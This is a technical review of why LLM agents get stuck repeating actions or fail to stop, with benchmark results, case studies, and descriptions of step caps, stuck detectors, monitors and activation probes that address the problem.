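*TIDE* (2026) compares 17 models in five environments: stacking blocks, crossing a grid (FrozenLake), Sudoku, household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), and online shopping (WebShop). It treats a run as a path through the possible states of the environment. A cycle is a stretch of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, and a single action that changes nothing also counts. Going round a cycle once may be useful exploration, so only immediate repeats of the same cycle count as looping:

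$$\text{loop ratio}=\frac{\text{actions in immediate repeats of a cycle}}{\text{all actions}}$$

If an agent walks into a wall four times in a row during a ten-action run, the last three attempts count, and the loop ratio is 30%. The table shows the results for some of the models:

| Model | Blocks | FrozenLake | Sudoku | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.0% | 63.3% | 15.7% | 10.4% | 17.5% |
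| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.8% | 32.0% | 22.5% | 0.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.0% | 37.7% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 28.5% | 9.8% | 34.3% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.0% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4 | 12.3% | 24.3% | 21.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 5.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 35.7% |

The larger Qwen3 thinking model looped less than the smaller one, but the larger Instruct model looped slightly more than its smaller counterpart in FrozenLake and ALFWorld. The Instruct results are exceptions to the claim in *TIDE* that larger models in a family consistently loop less. Training a model to reason also has no consistent effect on looping. Phi-4-reasoning looped much less than Phi-4 in FrozenLake but much more in WebShop.

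DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 0.2% in all five environments, but such a low ratio doesn't mean that a model never repeats a useless call. By the test of Chen and colleagues, in which one repeated call with the same result is enough, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a 2026 model, looped in 34% of CodeGym runs with its full history and in 47% to 64% when the software shortened the history, depending on the method. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three Gemini models they compared in this way, but shortening its history nearly tripled its rate. (The software summarized the Gemini models' histories at only 1,400 tokens, so that this would happen within short tasks.)

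The measured rate of repetition depends heavily on whether one counts runs or actions. With its full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of its runs, but repeated calls made up only 6.6% of its actions.

Researchers have also sorted failed runs by type. Chen and colleagues cite AgentBench, an earlier benchmark in which agents exceeded their task limits mainly because they repeated earlier content. They also cite MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, which includes step repetition. Bi and colleagues' ten-part taxonomy, which draws partly on the same work, separates a "step loop", in which an agent repeats earlier steps without good reason, from a "context miss", in which it overlooks relevant information in its history.

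Such labels mostly describe what went wrong, and one mistake can fit several of them. An agent that overlooks an earlier result and repeats the call arguably shows both a context miss and a step loop. Finding the cause from a log is also hard. When Bi and colleagues asked language models to do this directly, the best one, GPT-5.1, was right 18% of the time. Experiments that change one thing about an agent's situation are more informative.

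### An answer that does not change

In Zenkri and Brock's four-joint puzzle, an agent must free one particular joint. When it tries to move a joint that the others block, the state doesn't change. Zenkri and Brock suggest that this keeps agents in loops, because they see nothing new that would prompt them to try something else.

Their evidence comes from giving the agent worse information. OpenAI's o1 controlled a robot arm on a physical version of the puzzle, with ten trials for each of three kinds of input: colour images, colour images with depth, and an exact written description of every joint. It succeeded in eight of the ten trials with each kind. It needed 11 steps to reach that success rate with plain images and 15 with the exact descriptions, even though it misread the results of its actions 22% of the time from images and 5% from descriptions.

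Zenkri and Brock then removed the images and ran a simulated puzzle with GPT-4o, a cheaper model. The software reported the opposite of what the model's action had done with a set probability. They tried seven probabilities from 0% to 60%, with 30 trials each. Without false reports, the model solved 7 of 30 trials. With 40% false reports, it solved about 20, and the share of trials with an action loop fell by about a quarter from roughly 80%. Success fell and looping rose again at higher probabilities.

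This fits the idea that a changed observation, even a false one, can break a loop. But the evidence that fewer loops caused the improvement is weak. Under Zenkri and Brock's definition, even random choices often count as a loop. Successful trials are also shorter and have fewer chances to contain one, so the higher success rate may partly explain the drop in looping. Neither o1 nor GPT-4o is a current model, and Zenkri and Brock don't know whether newer ones behave the same way.

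Accurate observations aren't harmful in themselves. A simple strategy modelled on how people solve such puzzles also received the exact state of every joint, and it succeeded in every trial, reaching the 80% mark after 9 steps. It works out from its attempts which joints block which, so it learns something even when a joint doesn't move. To benefit from such a failure, an agent has to use it to rule something out and remember that it has done so.

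### When the record of a call is missing

Agents on long tasks often lose part of their history because the software replaces older messages with a summary. In CodeGym, summarizing the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens raised the share of looping runs from 29% to 57% for Qwen3-8B and from 26% to 38.5% for Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44% of runs with or without summarizing.

To test whether the missing record caused the repetition, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs, each after a summary and just before the model chose its next action. They made two versions of the history at each point, one with the most recent completed call and its result, and one without them. They then sampled the model's next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

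Another experiment used 150 moments at which the agent had started to loop, and 80 at which it had sensibly repeated a call because the result could have changed. The researchers varied what the model could see and measured how often it made the call in question:

| What the model sees | Useless repeat | Sensible repeat |
|---|---|---|
| History before the first call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, with a note proposing the call | 73.9% | 66.7% |
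| The same, with a note giving the expected result too | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| History ending just after the first call | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history up to the repeat | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without the first call and its result | 53.3% | 64.8% |

The model mostly treats a call as done once it has made the call and seen the result, but not when it has only planned the call. It can also tell the two kinds of repeat apart fairly well when it has the full history. The last two rows suggest that many useless repeats happen because the model can no longer see that it has already made the call.

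The wording of the record matters little. In a similar test, the model repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record, 17.6% with a single line stating the call and its result, and 43.3% with no record. Summaries that listed the agent's past actions barely helped, although these results suggest that a good summary should prevent most loops. The agent looped in 57% of runs with ordinary summaries, 52% when the summaries contained a trace of every call, and 63% when they contained a ledger of actions tried. With retrieval memory, which looks up older parts of the history, it looped in 43% of runs.

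Agents may repeat a failed action because the record of it loses influence as more history follows. In the table, the rate of useless repeats rose from 4.9% just after the first call to 16.5% by the time the loop began, although the record was still in context. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

Another option is to have ordinary software keep track of what the agent has examined. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) tests this on finding the root causes of 35 simulated cloud system failures. An ordinary agent using GPT-5.1 identified 11% of the root causes when judged by the majority of three runs. When its prompt told it to follow a systematic search procedure, it identified 3%. When a program carried out the search and called the model only to judge each component, the figure was 83%, and adding a way to revise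 earlier conclusions raised it to 89%. These figures measure accuracy rather than loops, and the program also changed how much evidence the model read. But they suggest that a model may fail to follow a search procedure on its own and still be useful when a program runs the procedure.

### How much damage the loops do

Looping runs failed more often than other runs in all six models that Chen and colleagues compared. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, 41% of looping runs failed, compared with 13% of the rest. A hard task may lead to both looping and failure, so this doesn't show that loops cause failure.

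The DeLoop training method collects moments when an agent looped and uses DPO to train it to prefer the first different action that later broke the loop. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the share of looping runs from 57% to 6%. Training on randomly paired actions from the agent's own runs didn't reduce looping, so the improvement came from learning which actions were repeats. DeLoop reduced looping without changing how the software summarized the history, which shows that loops also depend on how the model responds to that history.

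Before this training, looping runs of Qwen3-8B failed about 17 percentage points more often than other runs. If loops caused that whole difference, removing them from 51% of runs should have raised the success rate by about 9 points, but it rose by only 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a gain of 7 points, and the success rate rose by 7.2.

Loops may therefore be an obstacle for the larger model, while the smaller one often fails for other reasons. But training also shortened Qwen3-8B's runs from an average of 15 steps to fewer than 5, although only a quarter of its actions had been repeated calls. Training may have removed some useful actions along with the repeats.

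### Copying from the history

A common explanation for action loops is that an agent imitates its own history. If the context contains several failed calls of the same form, another such call becomes more likely, just as repeated sentences make another copy more likely. Errors could then lead to more errors, even if each failed call returned a clear error message.

In the CodeGym experiments, the chance that Qwen3-8B would make the same call next fell from 74% to 5% when it could see that it had just made that call. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for sentences, where one earlier copy raised the probability of most tokens. Unlike plain text, an agent's history contains the result as well as the call, and training may have taught the model not to request a result it already has.

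This doesn't rule out imitation in long loops, because Chen and colleagues tested moments when the agent was about to repeat a call for the first time. A missing record can't easily explain a long loop. An agent that repeats a call with probability 49% each time will do so ten times in a row only about once in 1,300 attempts. For loops to average 250 repeats, the chance of leaving must be only about 0.4% each time. The chance could be that low because of self-reinforcement, or because a fully deterministic agent receives the same input again.

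Unlike a growing text, an agent's history can return to an earlier state if it is shortened. In CodeGym, the software keeps the instructions, the task, the six most recent messages and a summary of everything in between. If those six messages all come from the same repeated call and the summary is unchanged, the model receives exactly the same input as before. With greedy decoding, it must then choose the same action.

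There is also evidence that an agent's history can make it perform worse. *TIDE* tests each agent both with its complete history and with only the task and the current observation. Several models did better without their history in FrozenLake, where the solution can be worked out without feedback from earlier moves. This is what we would expect if past mistakes make new ones more likely, but irrelevant text might also distract the model, which is the explanation *TIDE* favors. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agents looped less without their history.

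### No accepted way to stop

Some loops end when the agent submits an answer. In one CodeGym run, the agent kept searching for unvisited land until it called the tool that ends the task, with the answer 1. An agent may already have everything it needs but still has to recognize that another search won't find anything. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) lists a related failure, in which an agent carries out several operations, not necessarily repeated ones, and reaches the task limit without submitting its final answer.

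Stopping is harder still if the task is impossible and the instructions leave no way to say so. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, for example, the ordinary agent gets a fixed set of data from a past incident and is instructed not to search for more and never to leave an alert unexplained. If the data don't explain an alert, the agent can't stop without disobeying an instruction. The required answer format does let it mark an alert as unexplained, which contradicts the prompt. The paper doesn't test whether this conflict made any runs longer, so the example illustrates the proposed cause but isn't evidence for it.

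Sometimes an action is repeated because the surrounding program retries it, rather than because the model chooses to try again. Hou and colleagues found a planner in LiteRAG, an open-source project, that prompts a model for a plan and repeats the request until the software can parse the reply. If the model keeps producing the same badly formatted plan, the requests continue, and the model can't end the run by explaining that it has no valid plan.

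### Agents that pass work back and forth

Several agents working together can get stuck in a loop even when no single agent is obviously repeating itself. Suppose one agent writes a report and another reviews it. The reviewer asks for more detail, the writer adds it, and the reviewer then finds the report too long. Each agent responds reasonably to the latest message, but if the writer cuts the added detail, the report is back where it started.

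AutoGen, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, lets a developer end a conversation after a maximum number of turns or when a message meets a chosen condition. Without a maximum, the conversation ends only if an agent writes a message that meets the condition. Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 agent projects for code that could run without end, including exchanges between agents. They report 68 failures of all kinds, and in every one the repeating path had no firm limit. This is roughly one failure per hundred projects, but it counts faults in code, not how often agents get stuck passing work to each other.

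A system can get stuck even when every step is valid. In *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024), models had to guide several agents across a map. The models easily followed the rule that an agent may move only to a neighbouring square. But in 77% of the failures, the agents began to move back and forth in one part of the map. The remaining failures were very long detours.

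### The query that ran 254 times

An agent can also get stuck on an action that succeeds. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes an experiment at Funnel, whose internal agent answers questions about business data. The software randomly assigned each new task to either the open model GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM executed the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, and the query succeeded every time.

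In one of these runs, GLM tried to get more data than the first 20 rows, which were all the tool displayed of any result. Repeating the same query could only return the same preview. At GLM's average of 7.8 seconds per model call, 254 calls would take about 33 minutes, not counting the time to run the queries.

The model, the tool and the software all seem to have contributed:

- GLM kept repeating the query although the result gave it no reason to expect more rows. Opus coped with most of the system's faults.
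- The tool reported success without making it clear enough that its output was only a preview, or how to get the rest.
- The software had no safeguard against repeated calls, and some of its saved instructions referred to tables and fields that didn't exist.

It is harder to tell how much each contributed. Because the software assigned each task to only one model, Opus may never have faced the two tasks on which GLM got stuck. It is also unclear from the account whether the software shortened GLM's history during these runs, which could have removed the evidence that GLM had already tried the query.

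Across the experiment, GLM made 66% more tool calls than Opus (about 19 per task against 11). It took 14% longer to finish its tasks, although each of its model calls took less than half as long as Opus's. A few extreme runs can strongly affect an average, and the number of tasks is unknown. If GLM had handled 100 tasks, these two loops alone would have added nearly four calls per task, almost half the difference between the models.

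This is one engineer's account of his own company's system, without published logs. He reports similar tendencies in two other open models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 27B, but gives no loop counts for them. He also says that GLM-5.2 now works well and that the company has since moved to GLM-5.3, but doesn't say which change stopped the repeated queries.

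## Limits and stuck detectors around an agent

The software around an agent can stop a loop without changing the model. A cap on steps, time or money needs no information about what the agent is doing. A repetition detector needs the history of actions, and a progress test also needs information about what the task requires. This extra information lets the software act sooner, but detectors and progress tests can miss a loop, so an agent needs a cap as well.

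### Caps on steps, time and money

Raising a step cap helps only if the agent makes good use of the extra steps. *CANDID* uses the OSWorld benchmark to test small open models that operate a desktop computer. Doubling the cap from 50 to 100 steps left Qwen3-VL-30B's success rate at about 35% and OpenCUA-7B's at 26% to 27%. Higher caps mostly replaced runs that ran out of steps with runs in which the agent wrongly declared the task done.

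The cost of a run can grow much faster than its number of steps, because the software normally sends the whole history back to the model each time. If every step adds $m$ tokens, a run of $n$ steps makes the model read

$$m\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens per step, that is about 1.3 million tokens for 50 steps and 31 million for 250. Five times as many steps therefore cost about 25 times as much, before any discount for text that the model service has kept from earlier calls. A developer who mainly wants to limit spending should cap spending directly.

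A simple cap can also stop an agent before it gives the user an answer. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about long videos and must answer before it stops. The cap is 125 software steps, and a tool call usually takes three, so the agent can make about 42 calls. When there is no room for another call, the software disables the tools and calls the model one last time, which forces it to answer in text. On 217 questions chosen because they tended to cause loops, every run ended, whichever cap the researchers used. The design guarantees that runs end, so this result doesn't show that the forced answers were good.

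The software also warns the model when it has used 65%, 80% and 90% of its steps. Each warning states how many calls remain and tells the model to stop rechecking, settle conflicting evidence by majority vote, and commit to an answer. The last warning comes with about four calls left. Most runs finish before the first warning, so the warnings mainly affect runs that are already going badly.

### A limit has to cover the path that repeats

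Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 agent projects with a program that finds code that can lead back to itself, checks whether this cycle can keep calling a model or adding to the history, and then looks for a limit on it. The program flagged 340 cycles. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 findings, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

A limit somewhere in the program isn't enough, because it may not cover the loop that calls the model. In the web-search code from Bisheng, for example, the outer loop calls the model again, so a cap on the inner loop would limit the number of searches per reply but not the number of replies.

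A cap on the agent's steps might not help either, because the Bisheng code sits inside a wrapper that other software can treat as a single model call. An agent capped at 50 steps could get stuck inside the first step and never reach the second. The limit has to be on the outer loop, or be a time limit that can interrupt the whole call.

The same problem arises when one agent does a job and another evaluates it. Suppose the first agent may take ten turns per attempt, and the evaluator sends the work back until it passes. Each attempt stays within the cap, but nothing limits the number of attempts.

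Unlimited retries were the most common fault, accounting for 17 of the 68 cases. In a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for developers, when the model returns an empty reply, the code adds "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries.

The scan's six false alarms all involved a real limit that it didn't recognize, such as a default setting of three iterations. The researchers also found seven faults that the scan had missed while they were checking warnings from two other methods, so 68 is probably an undercount. The scan can't detect an agent that wastes all its steps within a proper limit, because that depends on what the model does.

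### Detectors that compare actions

OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building software agents, includes a stuck detector that is on by default. It examines the history since the user's last message and can halt the run when it finds one of five patterns:

- the same action produces the same result four times;
- the same action produces an error three times;
- the agent sends three messages in a row without user input or progress;
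- two different actions, each with an unchanging result, alternate for six cycles;
- the history is too long for the model, and the resulting error keeps coming back.

An earlier version of the OpenHands code looked for alternation only in the last six actions, or three rounds instead of six. It also counted messages only if they were identical, and reported the last pattern only after ten attempts in a row to shorten the history.

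OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* describes a more gradual response. The detector is an optional part of the agent toolkit from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies. It counts how often the model repeats a call with the same inputs after receiving the earlier result, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. By default, it only records the repetition at a count of two. At three, it refuses to run the call and returns an error explaining why, and at six it ends the run.

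Suppose an agent looks for a setting in settings.json, which doesn't exist. It tries to read the file twice, lists the folder, then goes back to the same file. The table is based on the assumptions that OpenHands requires the three errors to be consecutive, as the earlier code did, and that OpenRouter includes the first call in its count.

| Step | Agent's call | OpenHands | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
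| 1 | Read settings.json | First error | Count 1 |
| 2 | Read settings.json | Second error in a row | Count 2, recorded |
| 3 | List the folder | Sequence broken | Count stays at 2 |
| 4 | Read settings.json | First error | Count 3, refused |
| 5 | Read settings.json | Second error in a row | Count 4, refused |
| 6 | Read settings.json | Third error in a row, run halted | Count 5, refused |
| 7 | Read settings.json | | Count 6, run ended |

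OpenRouter intervenes first because using another tool doesn't reset its count. From step 4 the agent also receives a new message, which might lead it to try something else before the run ends. But if the developer enables refusals without the final stop, the model can keep requesting the refused call until another limit ends the run.

OpenHands is better at detecting an agent that alternates between two missing files, because it has a rule for alternation. OpenRouter's count restarts when the inputs to a tool change, so in this case it never gets past one. But OpenHands compares the agent's stated reasoning as well as its action, so an agent that makes the same call with a new explanation each time can escape its rules for repeated actions. OpenRouter compares only the inputs, so a new explanation doesn't restart its count.

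Neither detector reliably recognizes a web search repeated in different words. OpenRouter lets a developer define which calls count as the same, for instance by ignoring capitalization and extra spaces in a query, or a timestamp that changes with every call. These rules still won't match a reworded query to the original.

Legitimate polling can trigger both detectors. OpenHands treats an agent as stuck if it checks a job four times and gets "pending" each time, but not if the reported percentage keeps rising. OpenRouter ignores the result and refuses the third check either way, unless the developer exempts the tool. The earlier OpenHands code had a similar weakness with terminal commands. It compared the command and its exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded, but not the text it printed, so it treated a rising percentage as an unchanged result.

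Exempting a tool prevents these false alarms, but then only a cap will stop an agent that keeps polling a dead job. For ordinary tools, exact matching can still prevent many wasted calls. OpenRouter's default settings would have refused the third of the 254 identical database queries at Funnel and ended the run at the sixth.

### Testing for progress

A progress test can avoid some of these mistakes because it measures what the actions achieve. If the task is to fix 12 failing software tests, for example, the agent's software could count the failures after every step and intervene after ten steps without improvement. This would catch a loop even if every action looked different. But it would also stop an agent that needed 15 steps to read the code before making its first repair. Many tasks also have nothing comparable to count.

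*CANDID* first runs a simple check for repeated actions, then has the model judge whether it is making progress. This second step can keep an agent from being treated as stuck when it has a good reason to repeat itself. However, the small model that makes this judgement is the same one that may be stuck, so it may also misjudge its own progress.

Some monitors predict failure without identifying a loop. *StopLoss* (2026) trains a small monitor on finished runs labelled as successes or failures, then uses it to stop new runs that seem likely to fail. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the model's internal activations and lets the developer choose what share of successful runs the monitor must let finish.

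As *StopLoss* points out, predicting failures well doesn't guarantee a saving. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and half of them succeed, so each success costs $2. A monitor stops 30 failing runs and five that would have succeeded, all halfway through, which saves $17.50. If monitoring costs 5 cents a run, the 45 remaining successes cost $1.94 each. If it costs 50 cents a run, they cost $2.94 each, which is more than they would cost without the monitor.

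The small monitor in *StopLoss* costs a tenth to a hundredth as much per check as a general-purpose model acting as a judge. It had a lower cost per remaining success than every judge in all four combinations of agent and benchmark. It was trained only on runs from GPT models, so it may work less well on agents built with other models.

### Getting an agent out of a loop

The simplest response is to tell the model that it is repeating itself. In *CANDID*, Qwen3-VL-30B repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time after such a warning. After the agent had repeatedly failed to turn on a switch, one warning just restated the instruction to turn it on. The model had to write the advice itself, so a stronger model might benefit more.

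*CANDID* instead has the model propose four actions at temperature 1, removes any that would continue the loop, and lets the model choose from the rest. In one case, an agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty, and one of the alternatives was to type the web address directly. A stuck model can often propose useful alternatives like this. When Qwen3-VL-30B was repeating itself, the four proposals were all different in 48% of cases and all the same in 8%.

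The effect on finished tasks is smaller. Warnings raised Qwen3-VL-30B's success rate from 35.3% to 37.0%, while *CANDID* raised it to 38.8%. But *CANDID* also made this model less likely to stop too early, by ending a task only if every proposal agreed it was done. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B received only the loop recovery, which raised its success rate by 2.0 percentage points under the same 50-step cap. The larger model gained 1.7 points from warnings, so it's unclear how much more the filtering helps finish tasks than warnings do.

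Leaving a loop can also lead to a different failure. With loop recovery alone, Qwen3-VL-30B looped much less but more often marked unfinished tasks as done. Sampling several proposals at every step, instead of only when something seemed wrong, reduced its success rate to 23.5% and greatly increased the number of runs that reached the cap.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, compare a higher temperature with a summarized history. The authors, Keyu Duan, Michael Shieh, Lijun Wu and Longxu Dou, study agents that work through a computer's command line. They found that the entropy of an agent's actions, calculated from its token probabilities, gradually falls for tens to hundreds of turns before a loop. They use this fall as a warning sign, comparing recent actions with those from runs that didn't loop. The table shows the share of runs that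 looped:

| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature reduced looping slightly more than summarization did in both models, but the researchers prefer summarization because it better preserves accuracy in strong models. Neither method cut the looping rate below 60% of its original level.

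These results seem to conflict with the CodeGym experiments, where summarizing the history roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's looping rate and a higher temperature didn't help. Timing may be one reason. The summaries in CodeGym often removed the record of a call before the agent had repeated it, while a summary made when an agent is already becoming repetitive may remove text that it would otherwise copy. The CodeGym experiments also counted a single useless repeat as a loop, and a higher temperature may be better at breaking long loops than at preventing first repeats.

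A completely fresh context would remove the repetitive text, but also the evidence that an action had failed. Keeping one line that states a call and its result may be a workable compromise, since in the CodeGym results such a line prevented repeats almost as well as the original record. After OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, shortens the history, an extra check monitors a set number of attempts and reports an error if the agent keeps making the same call.

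OpenRouter can also give the next turn to a stronger model and then switch back to the cheaper one. Its example configuration does this at the third repeat, and at most twice per conversation to limit the cost. Switching early may be better, because in the experiments on reasoning models, even QwQ-32B got stuck when it continued text that was already repetitive. A stronger agent model might get stuck too if it received the whole repetitive history.

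A person can often tell whether repetition is sensible when a detector can't. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* pauses after three identical calls and asks the user whether to allow another. If the user agrees, the software lets the call through once, then resumes checking. Otherwise, it adds a message to guide the model and resets the detector. Asking the user allows legitimate polling to continue, but it can interrupt them repeatedly, and an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for an answer.

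If nothing else works, the software has to end the run with the task unfinished. OpenRouter closes any open tool calls with an error and keeps the conversation in a form the user can resume. A new message from the user lets the agent continue, but the repeat counts carry over, so the detector can respond quickly if the agent returns to the same call.

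## What failures to stop show about how models represent being finished

Caps and detectors are needed when a model doesn't end its run on its own. The model may have no internal representation of being finished, or it may have one that fails to make it stop.

### Three hypotheses

Call a pattern in a model's activations a completion signal if it depends on whether the task is finished, and not just on how the text looks. Three hypotheses could then explain a failure to stop:

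- Habit: the model has no completion signal. It has only learned where texts tend to end, from cues such as length, layout and closing phrases.
- Disconnection: the model has a completion signal, but the signal has too little influence on the end token.
- Breakdown: the signal works in ordinary text but goes wrong in the unfamiliar state of a loop.

The hypotheses make different predictions about loops that start after the model has found the answer, as Phi-4-reasoning's often did. If the habit hypothesis is right, the activations contain only the cues, and the run continues because a page of repeated lines doesn't look like the end of a reply. If disconnection is right, the activations show throughout the loop that the task is finished. If breakdown is right, they show this until the loop begins and then become wrong or uninformative.

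Loops that start before a model reaches an answer are a less useful test of how it represents being finished. OpenThinker-3 never solved the problem about pairing twelve letters, so a correct completion signal would have indicated that the task was unfinished. The model lacked an effective signal that it was making no progress.

A completion signal can also stay accurate and keep its usual influence, yet fail to end the loop. Suppose that in ordinary text another token scores 3 higher than the end token, and the completion signal adds 5 to the end token's score. The end token then leads by 2 and, if these are the only two candidates, has a probability of 88% at temperature 1. In a loop, self-reinforcement might raise the other token's initial lead to 8. The same signal then leaves the end token 3 behind, with a probability of 4.7%. This counts as disconnection, but only inside the loop, so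 researchers would have to measure the signal's effect on the end token as well as the signal itself.

### Learning where texts end

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, compared networks trained to predict an end token with networks trained without one. They first trained small LSTMs on strings of brackets that must close in the right order, such as "([()])", and tested them on strings ten times as long. With brackets nested up to six deep, the networks trained with an end token scored 68% for choosing the correct closing bracket, compared with 98% for those trained without one.

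The activations may explain why. In both kinds of network, they clustered according to which brackets were still open, but training with the end token also stretched each cluster out by position in the string. On strings longer than those seen in training, the activations of networks trained this way piled up at the ends of the clusters or left them, and the networks lost track of the brackets. Newman and colleagues suspect that these networks tracked position to predict where a string would end.

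The training data encouraged this. A string may end wherever all its brackets are closed, but the examples with six levels were all between 184 and 228 brackets long, so the end token never followed an earlier point where all brackets were closed. The model learned something closer to "all brackets closed after about 200 brackets" than to the designer's condition, "all brackets closed", which is the kind of learning the habit hypothesis describes.

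Yet the networks also represented whether a string was allowed to end. A linear probe could read this from the activations with 100% accuracy at the training lengths and at least 90% accuracy on longer strings, even in networks that had never seen an end token. A network has to track open brackets to predict the next bracket, so it can represent that a string could end without linking that to an end token.

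The second task, SCAN, turns instructions into actions. For example, "walk left twice" becomes turn left, walk, turn left, walk. The networks learned from outputs up to a set length and then had to produce longer ones. The table shows how often the whole output was correct:

| Network and longest training output | Ends by itself | End token blocked, correct length supplied | Trained without an end token, correct length supplied |
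|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 22 actions | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| LSTM, 40 actions | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer, 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| Transformer, 36 actions | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The LSTMs trained with an end token tended to repeat their last action or produce unrelated ones when the token was blocked. Once the end token had become the top prediction, their activations stayed in one cluster. So a network may start to repeat itself if it reaches the state for ending but can't end. Sampling rules that drop the end token could conceivably cause the same behavior in a language model.

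These results may not carry over to ordinary language. In German-to-English translation, training without the end token did not consistently help, perhaps because real sentences contain other clues to their length.

### Reading how much is left

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, looked for a similar representation of length in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the activations at each token to estimate how many tokens of the reply remained. For Llama-3.1-8B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the estimates were off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median.

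The researchers also estimated the total length from the end of the prompt and counted down by one per token. This gave an error of 44 tokens, so the activations during the reply contained information that the first estimate lacked. The running estimate was more accurate than the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and its error was more than one token lower than the countdown's in 13.

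Learned answer lengths could also explain these results. A model might have learned that answers to a certain kind of question run to about 200 tokens, and track roughly how far along it is, without representing whether it has solved the problem. In the GSM8K test, the length and wording of the prompt alone accounted for half of the initial estimate's improvement over the median.

Better evidence of a completion signal would be an estimate that changes when the model discovers a mistake. In Qwen3-4B's replies, the probe's estimate rose by 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait" and hardly changed at comparable positions. But "Wait" usually comes before a lot more text, so the probe may have been responding just to the word.

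The study by Merzouk and colleagues doesn't test loops. It used only replies that ended naturally within 1,024 tokens, because the remaining length of a cut-off reply is unknown. For Llama, this filter removed less than 1% of replies to GSM8K, about 15% on harder mathematics problems, and 31% to 37.5% on a collection of long reasoning problems. It would also have removed any reply that looped until the limit. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show whether a model can detect that it will overrun the limit.

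Duan and colleagues found that the activations for the same word became almost identical in successive copies of a loop. A linear probe that estimates the number of remaining tokens takes a weighted sum of the activations, so we can infer that its estimate would barely change from one copy to the next in an established loop. In normal text, the number of remaining tokens would fall by 20 with every 20-token sentence.

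This supports the idea that a countdown signal breaks down, but not that a signal that the answer has been found does, because that signal should stay the same when nothing has changed.

### A count that controls the end

In a small network, researchers can edit the internal state and check whether the output ends at a different point. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained recurrent networks to read eight symbols, copy them two, three or four times as instructed, and then produce an end token. The training treated the end token like any other token.

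In five networks of a standard type, the state mainly reflected the symbols being copied and how many tokens remained. A network with two copies left was in nearly the same state whether the instruction was for three copies or four. The average distance between such states was about a sixth of the distance between states one copy apart.

Dräger used separate examples to learn how the network's state changes when one fewer copy remains, then applied that change between two copies. In 94.4% of new sequences, the network ended one copy early and got every symbol right. Adding only the average change worked in 73% of cases, and a transformation learned from mismatched examples never produced a correct output. The representation of what remains therefore controls when these networks stop.

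Dräger also tested linear state space models, a simpler kind of recurrent network. After Dräger disrupted the timing information, the models still copied at least 99.9% of symbols correctly, but they stopped at the intended step only 1.5% to 4.7% of the time. A model can therefore keep copying accurately when it fails to stop, much as it does in a loop.

The task is far simpler than most language model tasks. The instruction fixes the number of copies in advance, so the network never has to determine whether it has done enough. The network also doesn't receive its own output as input, which rules out the self-reinforcement that sustains loops in language models. The experiment shows that a completion signal can control when a network stops, but not that language models have such a signal.

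### Having the answer before stopping

A reasoning model may have the answer long before it stops reasoning. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) tests for this by giving a model the question and the first part of its own reasoning, ending the reasoning there, and asking for an answer. If a model reasons for 6,000 tokens but gives the same correct answer when cut off at any point after 2,000, the last 4,000 tokens made no difference to the result.

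Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether an intermediate answer was correct. Its predictions were accurate and well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it rated 80% likely to be correct should be correct. It could also predict correctness before the model had finished writing the answer. Using the probe to decide when to stop reduced token use by 24% without reducing performance. The researchers conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use this information.

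*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a larger saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its probe predicts which option the model will choose. Stopping once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. For one question, about the term "New World Order", the final answer could be decoded from the activations with high confidence from the first step, even though the model wrote that it needed to recall the term.

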